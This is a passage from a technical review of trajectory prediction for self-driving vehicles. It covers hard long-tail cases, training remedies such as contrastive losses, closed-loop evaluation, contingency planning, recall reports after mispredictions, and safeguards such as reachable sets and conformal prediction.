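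The oracle's 18.6 percent shows how much the limit of five scenes matters, since even a model built to cover every order needs more than five scenes when several pairs interact. Distance scores give a different ranking. Over the whole validation set, AgentFormer's best joint scene had a final error of 6.48 metres, compared with 8.41 for the oracle.

The study is small, with only six pairs whose recordings cover the full six seconds before the outcome was settled, and it tests only encounters that really took place. It also leaves open whether predicting the order explicitly would help. The Categorical Traffic Transformer is designed to do this, but Hugenholtz and colleagues could not reproduce its published results. With the released weights, all its predictions for a scene were identical and some vehicles had none, so the researchers warn that its poor scores don't represent its real performance.

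### What counts as a hard case

Research on the long tail, the many kinds of behaviour that are each rare, mostly measures errors on hard cases instead of counting how often a behaviour occurs. Makansi, Çiçek and colleagues (2021), in *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors*, call a case hard if a Kalman filter, a standard method for extrapolating smooth motion, makes a large error on it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *FEND*, instead use the final error of the neural network they set out to improve.

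On the hardest 1 percent of ETH/UCY, the model by Makansi and colleagues has a final error of 0.71 metres by the first definition and 2.33 metres by the second.

The second definition also makes new models look better than they are. Some of a network's worst cases are ones where its error was high by chance, and a different network of equal quality would do better on those. *SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) therefore added a test that ranks each model on its own worst cases. With five predictions over six seconds on nuScenes, SAIL had the lowest final error on its worst 1 percent, at 17.21 metres, compared with 18.78 for the next best model. Its average final error over all cases was 2.42 metres.

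Hard cases are not necessarily dangerous either. Rao and colleagues compared the 5 percent of nuScenes cases with the largest prediction errors and the 5 percent with the highest collision risk, measured by how soon two road users would collide. About 3 in 100 of the hard cases were also among the riskiest, compared with the 5 in 100 expected by chance. They suggest that some dangerous situations, such as one car steadily following another too closely, are easy to predict. A lower error on hard cases is therefore weak evidence of greater safety.

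### Reweighting and contrastive learning

The obvious remedies are to repeat hard cases in training or to give them more weight in the loss. Makansi and colleagues compared these two remedies to contrastive learning, which changes how the network represents the cases.

They had found that hard cases were scattered among easy ones in the network's internal features. A pedestrian who was about to swerve had features much like those of people walking straight on, and received much the same prediction. The contrastive loss brings cases of similar difficulty closer together:

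$$\mathcal L_i=-\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j\in P_i}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{m\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_m/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the feature vector of case *i*, $P_i$ contains the cases in the training batch with a similar Kalman error, and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between cases. The loss falls when $z_i$ points in the same direction as the vectors in $P_i$ and away from the other vectors in the batch. On its own, this loss would map all hard cases to the same point and destroy the information needed to predict their trajectories, so training adds it to the ordinary prediction loss.

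The table gives final errors in metres, for the best of several predictions.

| Training | ETH/UCY, all | ETH/UCY, hardest 1% | nuScenes, all | nuScenes, hardest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 1.02 |
| repeating hard cases | 0.53 | 1.22 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| more weight on hard cases | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 1.67 |
| contrastive loss | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

Repeating hard cases during training made predictions worse even for those cases, which Makansi and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the same few examples. Giving hard cases extra weight improved predictions for them on ETH/UCY but greatly increased the average error. Only the contrastive loss improved predictions for hard cases on both datasets without making predictions for other cases worse.

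The "ordinary" model in this table is Trajectron++ with its variational part replaced by several outputs and a winner-takes-all loss. On ETH/UCY, that change alone reduced the final error on the hardest 1 percent of cases from 1.23 to 0.87 metres, a larger reduction than the contrastive loss achieved afterwards. Training on the closest prediction seems to help with hard cases, although the best-of-k score used to measure them also counts only the closest prediction.

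Wang and colleagues pointed out that hard cases differ from each other. For example, a sharp turn and a sudden acceleration may be equally hard to predict but have little else in common. FEND therefore groups complete trajectories, past and future, into clusters and uses the contrastive loss to bring together cases from the same cluster. Another small network adjusts the decoder's weights for each case, because training a separate decoder for every rare cluster would overfit. On ETH/UCY, FEND reduced the final error on the hardest 1 percent from 2.54 to 2.13 metres and left the overall error at 0.32. On the Stanford Drone data, it reduced the error on the hardest 1 percent by 19 percent but raised the error on the easiest 95 percent by 3 percent.

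### The newest results and their cost

Later methods combine several of these ideas. In *AMD*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) also distort the training trajectories, for example by shifting them or removing points, and recompute the clusters as the features change. SAIL, their next model, learns to estimate each case's difficulty, collision risk and complexity of motion, and puts extra weight on cases whose features don't yet resemble those of their cluster. Its main training loss still includes the average error of the closest prediction.

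The table gives errors in metres for two-second forecasts on nuScenes.

| Method | Final error, hardest 1% | Average error, easiest 95% | Final error, easiest 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| contrastive loss (2021) | 2.85 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| FEND (2023) | 2.50 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| AMD (2025) | 1.66 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| SAIL (2026) | 1.58 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The SAIL paper reports a 29 percent improvement on the hardest cases over the next best method, CSD, which had an error of 2.22 metres. That comparison omits AMD, and SAIL's error is only 5 percent lower than AMD's. On ETH/UCY, some of SAIL's lead over FEND may come from making more predictions, since SAIL is set to make 25 and Wang and colleagues scored FEND on the best of 20.

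Both newer models have a higher average error on easy cases than FEND. For SAIL, Rao and colleagues describe this as a trade-off for concentrating on rare and difficult cases. However, the models also differ in their basic networks, and tests within the same network suggest there is no such trade-off. When Rao and colleagues removed all the long-tail components from AMD, the final error on the hardest 1 percent rose from 1.66 to 2.41 metres, and the average error on easy cases rose from 0.18 to 0.24 metres. Removing either of SAIL's contrastive losses also increased the errors in both groups. Unlike simple reweighting, these components therefore don't seem to reduce accuracy on common cases.

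SAIL's results for sudden braking, lane changes and other manoeuvres need checking, because all 24 error figures for four and six seconds are identical to those published for AMD. These figures therefore can't show whether SAIL handles the manoeuvres better than AMD.

### Clusters, experts and selective corrections

A GAN can also use its discriminator to find rare kinds of motion. *Context-free Self-Conditioned GAN for Trajectory Forecasting* (Rodrigues de Almeida, Gutierrez Maestro and Martinez Mozos, 2026; first published in 2022) groups complete trajectories into clusters by the features that the discriminator computes for them. During training, the generator receives the cluster number as an extra input, which is why the GAN is called self-conditioned.

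At test time the cluster is unknown, because it depends on the future. The researchers therefore use the clusters only to train a second, ordinary GAN, in which cluster *i* has the weight

$$\Lambda_i=\lambda_1\frac{\text{ADE}_i}{\text{ADE}_{\max}}+\lambda_2\frac{\text{FDE}_i}{\text{FDE}_{\max}}+\lambda_3\frac{n_i}{n}$$

The first two terms increase the weight of clusters on which the self-conditioned GAN made large errors. The last term increases the weight of clusters with a large share $n_i/n$ of the trajectories, so that a few outliers don't dominate. The weights apply to the distance loss, to how often each trajectory appears in a training batch, or to both.

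The gains were small. The researchers made one class of road users rare in data from the first Argoverse dataset, with 526 of 5,726 training trajectories. The average error of a single prediction for this class fell from 1.815 to 1.789 metres at best, which is less than the variation between training runs. For workers in an indoor pedestrian dataset, it fell from 0.642 to 0.625 metres. The overall error on Argoverse rose slightly. The final error was still 18 metres in the most difficult Argoverse cluster, which had 16 trajectories.

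Giving the self-conditioned GAN the correct cluster at test time lowered its overall final error on Argoverse to 2.89 metres, compared with 3.30 for the ordinary GAN. So the clusters contain useful information, but much of it is about the future and would not be available to a real predictor.

A mixture of experts divides the work among several subnetworks, and a router sets how much each contributes to a given scene. In *Addressing Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on 3,392 nuScenes scenes in which two road users were less than two seconds from a collision and the vehicle was turning, braking, accelerating or in dense traffic. The table gives the average error, in metres, of the best of five predictions.

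| Model | Turning | Dense traffic | Braking | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no experts | 1.86 | 1.52 | 1.64 | 1.55 |
| two experts | 1.46 | 1.24 | 1.32 | 1.21 |
| four experts | 1.38 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| six experts | 1.45 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.13 |

Adding more experts helped only up to a point, perhaps because each expert then has fewer examples to learn from. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of experts, because the model without them was worse than most of its competitors. LMTraj-SUP, a predictor based on a language model, had an error of 1.40 metres on turns, almost as low as that of the best version with experts.

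Another way to protect common cases is to leave their predictions unchanged. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) adds a correction based on symbolic reasoning to three trained predictors, with a gate that controls when it is applied. On the easier 60 to 70 percent of scenes, the average error hardly changed. In the worst tenth, the improvement was 9 to 19 times the average improvement over all scenes. As with FEND, the original predictor's errors define the worst cases, so some improvement there would be likely even by chance.

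### Behaviour that the data lack

None of these methods can repeat or reweight an example that nobody has recorded. Makansi and colleagues note that ETH/UCY and similar datasets contain no fatal collisions, and that the more dangerous a situation is, the fewer examples there are.

An unrecorded situation can be a new combination of familiar parts. In *LongComp*, Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025) grouped scenarios by the behaviour of the vehicle itself and of the road users around it, then kept some combinations out of the training data. A leading predictor's error was 5.0 percent higher on new combinations in the easier version of the test and 14.7 percent higher in the harder one. Adding modules that switch on according to the context, and training the model to estimate each scenario's difficulty, reduced these gaps to 2.8 and 11.5 percent and also improved accuracy on familiar combinations.

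Simulation can supply situations that are missing altogether. Rao and colleagues list recent methods that use diffusion models or language models to create difficult traffic scenes, but include none of them in their comparison. Makansi and colleagues objected in 2021 that even the most realistic simulations differ from real traffic, so a model may learn patterns specific to the simulator.

Extra examples also change the probabilities that a model learns. If 1 percent of cars turn and the training data contain every turn ten times, turns make up about 9 percent of the examples, and a model trained on likelihood will predict them about 9 percent of the time. Adding simulated turns has the same effect. Researchers can avoid this by choosing extra scenes based only on their observed past and keeping the real mix of futures, or by correcting the probabilities afterwards.

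Some rare behaviour comes without warning. In one failure that Makansi and colleagues show, a pedestrian unexpectedly turns back and walks off to the left. Better features can't help if nothing in the past distinguishes this pedestrian from the many who walk on. The model can then cover the turn only by predicting it for all of them, which uses up one of the k predictions for each pedestrian on a turn that almost never happens.

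## What do missed futures mean for a vehicle that plans with them?

If the predictions leave out a future that then happens, the vehicle may have no time to avoid a collision. If they give an unlikely future too much probability, the vehicle brakes unnecessarily, which is usually less dangerous but can cause rear-end collisions. Prediction errors measured on recordings do not reliably show how well a vehicle will drive.

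### How a planner uses the predictions

A planner chooses the vehicle's own trajectory for the next few seconds, carries out the first part, then plans again with new predictions. The simplest planners use only the most probable prediction for each road user. Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, consider this inadequate when safety is at stake.

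A planner can minimise the expected cost. For each candidate trajectory, it multiplies the cost of each possible outcome, such as a collision, a delay or an uncomfortable stop, by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then picks the trajectory with the smallest total. A worst-case planner ignores the probabilities and picks the trajectory whose worst outcome is least bad, which tends to make it overcautious.

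A branch planner, also called a contingency planner, prepares a separate plan for each predicted future but gives all the plans the same beginning. The vehicle can then wait to see what the other road user does. Bouzidi and colleagues minimise

$$\sum_{s}\pi_s\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}J(z_{k,s},u_{k,s})\qquad\text{with}\qquad u_{k,i}=u_{k,j}\ \text{ for }k\le k_b$$

Here $\pi_s$ is the probability of future *s*, *z* is the vehicle's state, *u* sets how fast its acceleration and steering angle change, and *J* is the cost at each time step. The condition on the right keeps the plans for any two futures *i* and *j* identical until step $k_b$. Separating the plans too early commits the vehicle to one while the future is still uncertain, and separating them too late may make it miss a useful manoeuvre. Each plan must also avoid a collision in its own future, however improbable that future is.

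More branches take more computing time, but keeping only the most probable futures could discard the dangerous one. Bouzidi and colleagues therefore compute a corridor of positions that the vehicle can reach without a collision in each predicted future. They merge similar corridors by keeping only the part they share, so the resulting plan is safe in each of those futures. The plan still offers no protection against a future that the predictor left out, because the guarantees of branch planning cover only the branches in the model (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*).

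### A pedestrian at the kerb

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian at 50 km/h, and there is a 2 percent chance that she steps out when it is 18 metres away. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 20.7 metres to stop, so it would hit her at about 22 km/h. From 40 km/h it needs 14.4 metres, so it would stop before reaching her.

The table gives invented costs for three actions, and the expected cost of each when the predictor omits the possibility that she steps out, gives it the correct probability, or overestimates its probability at 40 percent.

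| Action | Cost if she stays | Cost if she steps out | Expected cost, missing | Expected cost, 2% | Expected cost, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep driving at 50 km/h | 0 | 1,000 | **0** | 20 | 400 |
| slow to 40 km/h in advance | 1 | 51 | 1 | **2** | 21 |
| stop in advance | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | **10** |

If the future is missing from the predictions, the planner keeps driving at 50 km/h, and 20 of every 1,000 such encounters end in a collision. If the future has the correct probability, the planner slows down and has to brake hard in 20 encounters. If the probability is inflated, it stops every time, 980 times needlessly. At the true rate of 2 percent, the average penalty per encounter is 20 when the future is missing, 2 when its probability is correct and 10 when its probability is inflated.

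The inflated figure is realistic for the k-variety loss. Under the two-outcome formula, ideal training with 20 samples would raise a probability of 2 percent to about 45 percent. Smaller errors would not change the vehicle's speed, because the planner slows to 40 km/h for any probability between about 0.1 and 18 percent.

A worst-case planner would stop whether the predicted probability was 2 or 40 percent. A branch planner would rule out 50 km/h in both cases and would use the probability to choose between slowing and stopping. If the future is missing from the predictions, both planners would keep driving at 50 km/h.

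### Do more accurate predictors drive better?

Most benchmarks test predictors in open loop, by comparing predictions with a recording. In closed-loop testing, a vehicle acts on the predictions, which changes the situations it meets next. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of test for eight predictors, from constant velocity to neural networks.

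Tran and colleagues trained the learned predictors on recordings from a traffic simulator, then used each one to guide a car through 50 scenarios in the same simulator, where other road users react to the car. Of the two planners they tested, RVO simply avoids the predicted positions, while DESPOT accounts for uncertainty and interaction. The driving score combines safety, speed and smoothness. For safety, they counted how often the car came within one metre of another road user, because DESPOT seldom caused collisions.

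The table gives the correlation between prediction error and driving score, calculated from the changes in correlation that Tran and colleagues report. If more accurate predictors always led to better driving, the values would be close to −1.

| Prediction error | RVO | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| one prediction, on recordings | 0.00 | +0.65 |
| best of several predictions, on recordings | −0.70 | +0.20 |
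| one prediction, while driving | −0.77 | −0.51 |

The error of a single prediction, measured on recordings, was not a useful indicator of driving performance. With DESPOT, less accurate predictors even tended to result in better driving, though this trend was not statistically significant. The error measured while driving was a much better indicator.

Tran and colleagues attribute this difference to the "dynamics gap". A predictor affects how the car drives, which affects how others behave, whereas a recording stays the same. By their calculation, the gap explains 77.0 percent of the mismatch between recorded-data error and driving performance for RVO and 70.3 percent for DESPOT. Changing to best-of-several errors also removes 70 percent of the mismatch for RVO, so these percentages are not separate shares of a whole. The error measured during driving also comes from the same runs as the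 driving score, so smooth driving may lower that error by making other road users easier to predict.

Computing time also mattered. The next table shows DESPOT's driving scores when the simulator ran in real time and when it ran more slowly, giving the planner 10 or 30 times as long to compute.

| Predictor | Time per prediction | Real time | 10 times as long | 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
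| constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT, a transformer | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| nearest neighbours | 224 ms | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

The DESPOT planner runs the predictor many times for each decision, so a slow predictor leaves it little time to search for a good plan. Extra time helped the slower predictors most, but constant acceleration still had the highest score. The result may not hold for planners that need only one set of predictions per decision.

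### Later closed-loop studies

Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, tested newer predictors in 50 interactive scenes from nuPlan, a collection of real driving logs with a simulator. They compared a planner that uses only the most probable prediction with a branch planner that uses six. They also made versions of the predictors with 50 to 86 percent fewer parameters.

| Predictor | Best-of-6 average error | Collisions, most probable only | Collisions, branch planner | Overall score, branch planner |
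|---|---|---|---|---|
| recorded future | 0 m | 12% | 2% | 0.881 |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 12% | 8% | 0.818 |
| MTR, smaller | 0.98 m | 16% | 2% | 0.850 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 14% | 6% | 0.837 |
| Wayformer, smaller | 0.88 m | 10% | 4% | 0.836 |
| Autobot | 1.07 m | 14% | 8% | 0.790 |
| Autobot, smaller | 1.18 m | 14% | 4% | 0.805 |

Wayformer had the lowest error of the networks, but the branch planner drove best with the smaller MTR. One collision changes a collision rate by two percentage points, so the differences between predictors are uncertain. The evidence for the branch planner is stronger, because it had fewer collisions than the other planner with every predictor. However, its advantage was just as clear when both planners received the recorded future and had no alternatives to cover, so some of the improvement must come from other differences between the planners, such as the branch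 planner's lower average speed.

The other road users in these scenes repeated their recorded motion whatever the car did, so the study cannot test how the car influences them. It does support the finding that small gains in accuracy need not improve driving. Bouzidi and colleagues also found that predictions unsteady from one moment to the next made the simpler planner drive jerkily, whereas Tran and colleagues found little connection between steadiness and driving performance.

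In *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026), training predictors in closed loop made little difference to a single six-second prediction. The benefit grew as the vehicle made new predictions more often, so a test with one prediction per scene would show little of it.

Recorded data can still help predict how well a planner drives if the score measures the consequences for driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results for eight complete planning methods. Their ranking by a composite score from recorded scenes was almost the same as their ranking in closed-loop driving, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.83 for the part of the score that measures progress along the route, but only 0.45 for the collision part.

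Reliable uncertainty estimates may also matter more than a small reduction in distance error. In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026), a planner with better-calibrated predictions of pedestrians took safer paths, but its routes were longer and it waited more. Modest improvements in calibration brought no noticeable benefit.

### Recalls after wrong predictions

In the United States, companies report safety defects in self-driving software to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration as recalls, even if an update has already fixed the problem. Several of these filings describe software that wrongly predicted how another road user would move.

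Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) describes a crash in which a Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic. Its software predicted that a speeding car in a right-turn lane would turn right into its path, so the Cruise car braked in the junction. The other car went straight on and hit it. Cruise recalled 80 units of the software and counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless turns of this kind. The police put most of the blame on the other driver.

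The following year, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the rear section of the bus had hidden the front section. The software predicted the bus's motion as if the front were still moving and the rear would follow, although the bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late. This recall covered 300 units.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covers 444 vehicles. Two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it backwards and at an angle. Waymo lists the defect as incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's motion but leaves the field for the defect's cause blank.

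In a later case, Zoox recalled 270 vehicles. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the company blames an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a car creeping out of a driveway would enter the road. The car stopped instead, and the Zoox vehicle, which had planned its path around the prediction, could not avoid hitting it. Zoox found that the problem arose only above 40 mph (64 km/h).

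Needless braking has also led to collisions. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) lists three possible causes of unexpected braking, one of which is wrong prediction of vehicles or cyclists close behind. The report covers 1,194 vehicles and eight collisions that may be related to the braking. Zoox reported that two motorcycles ran into the backs of its test vehicles in April 2024 after the test vehicles braked unnecessarily hard. In one case, the software had "incorrectly anticipated a collision".

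Three recalls from the second half of 2026 do not name misprediction as the cause. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) attributes unsafe lane changes to inaccurate manoeuvres made "with high confidence", which could involve prediction, planning or both. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo issued the other two, which cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, because vehicles had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

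None of the filings gives the type of predictor, its training loss or the set of futures it predicted. In the 2022 Cruise collision, the predictor may have left out "straight on" or given it a low probability. The recalls show that wrong predictions can cause collisions, but they are not evidence of a fault in the k-variety loss.

### Safeguards against missing futures

A reachable set contains every position that a road user could occupy at a given time under stated physical limits. If the planner avoids the whole set, it doesn't matter whether the predictor included the right future. For a pedestrian at position $y_0$ with a maximum speed $v_{\max}$, a simple reachable set after *t* seconds is

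$$R(t)=\{\,y:\lVert y-y_0\rVert\le v_{\max}t\,\}$$

This can be very restrictive. A pedestrian one metre from the car's path who walks at up to 1.5 m/s can reach the path in 0.67 seconds. To be certain of either stopping in time or passing first, the car in the earlier example could drive no faster than about 8 km/h, even ignoring its length.

Practical methods therefore assume more about other road users, for example that they obey traffic rules. Zheng and colleagues describe one method that repeatedly checks that the vehicle still has a safe way to stop. The guarantee fails if another road user breaks the assumed rules, and the emergency manoeuvre could then itself cause a collision.

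Conformal prediction instead uses past errors to draw a region around the predictions. For each of *n* recorded scenes that the predictor was not trained on, one measures how far the recorded path strays from the closest predicted path at its worst moment. The radius *r* of the region is the error at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

when the errors are in increasing order. With 999 scenes and α = 0.05, *r* is the 950th smallest error. If the new scene comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. The region therefore contains the whole true path with a probability of at least 95 percent, even if the predictor is poor.

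That guarantee holds on average over scenes, so the region can still exclude a rare mode. Suppose the closest prediction is within 0.5 metres for the 98 percent of pedestrians who stay on the pavement and 3 metres off for the 2 percent who step out. A region that covers 95 percent of pedestrians needs a radius of at most 0.5 metres and can miss everyone who steps out. Covering 99 percent takes a radius of about 3 metres, and the car must keep that distance from every predicted path, even for people who stay on the pavement.

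The guarantee also depends on the recorded scenes being representative. They may not be if the car drives in a new city or if its own driving changes how others behave. Successive moments of one drive are also not independent, so 95 percent coverage per prediction doesn't mean 95 percent coverage for the whole journey.

A third safeguard is to detect unfamiliar scenes and respond by slowing down, leaving more space or stopping somewhere safe. One common method is to train several predictors and treat strong disagreement between them as a warning. Zheng and colleagues describe a controller that widens its safety margin as the estimated uncertainty grows, but the margin will be too small if the model underestimates how unfamiliar the scene is. They note that protection against unfamiliar situations still relies mostly on testing and has no formal guarantees.

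Detecting unfamiliar scenes also does little to help with rare behaviour in familiar ones. A pedestrian waiting at a kerb is a common sight, so nothing in the scene would trigger a warning before she steps into the road.
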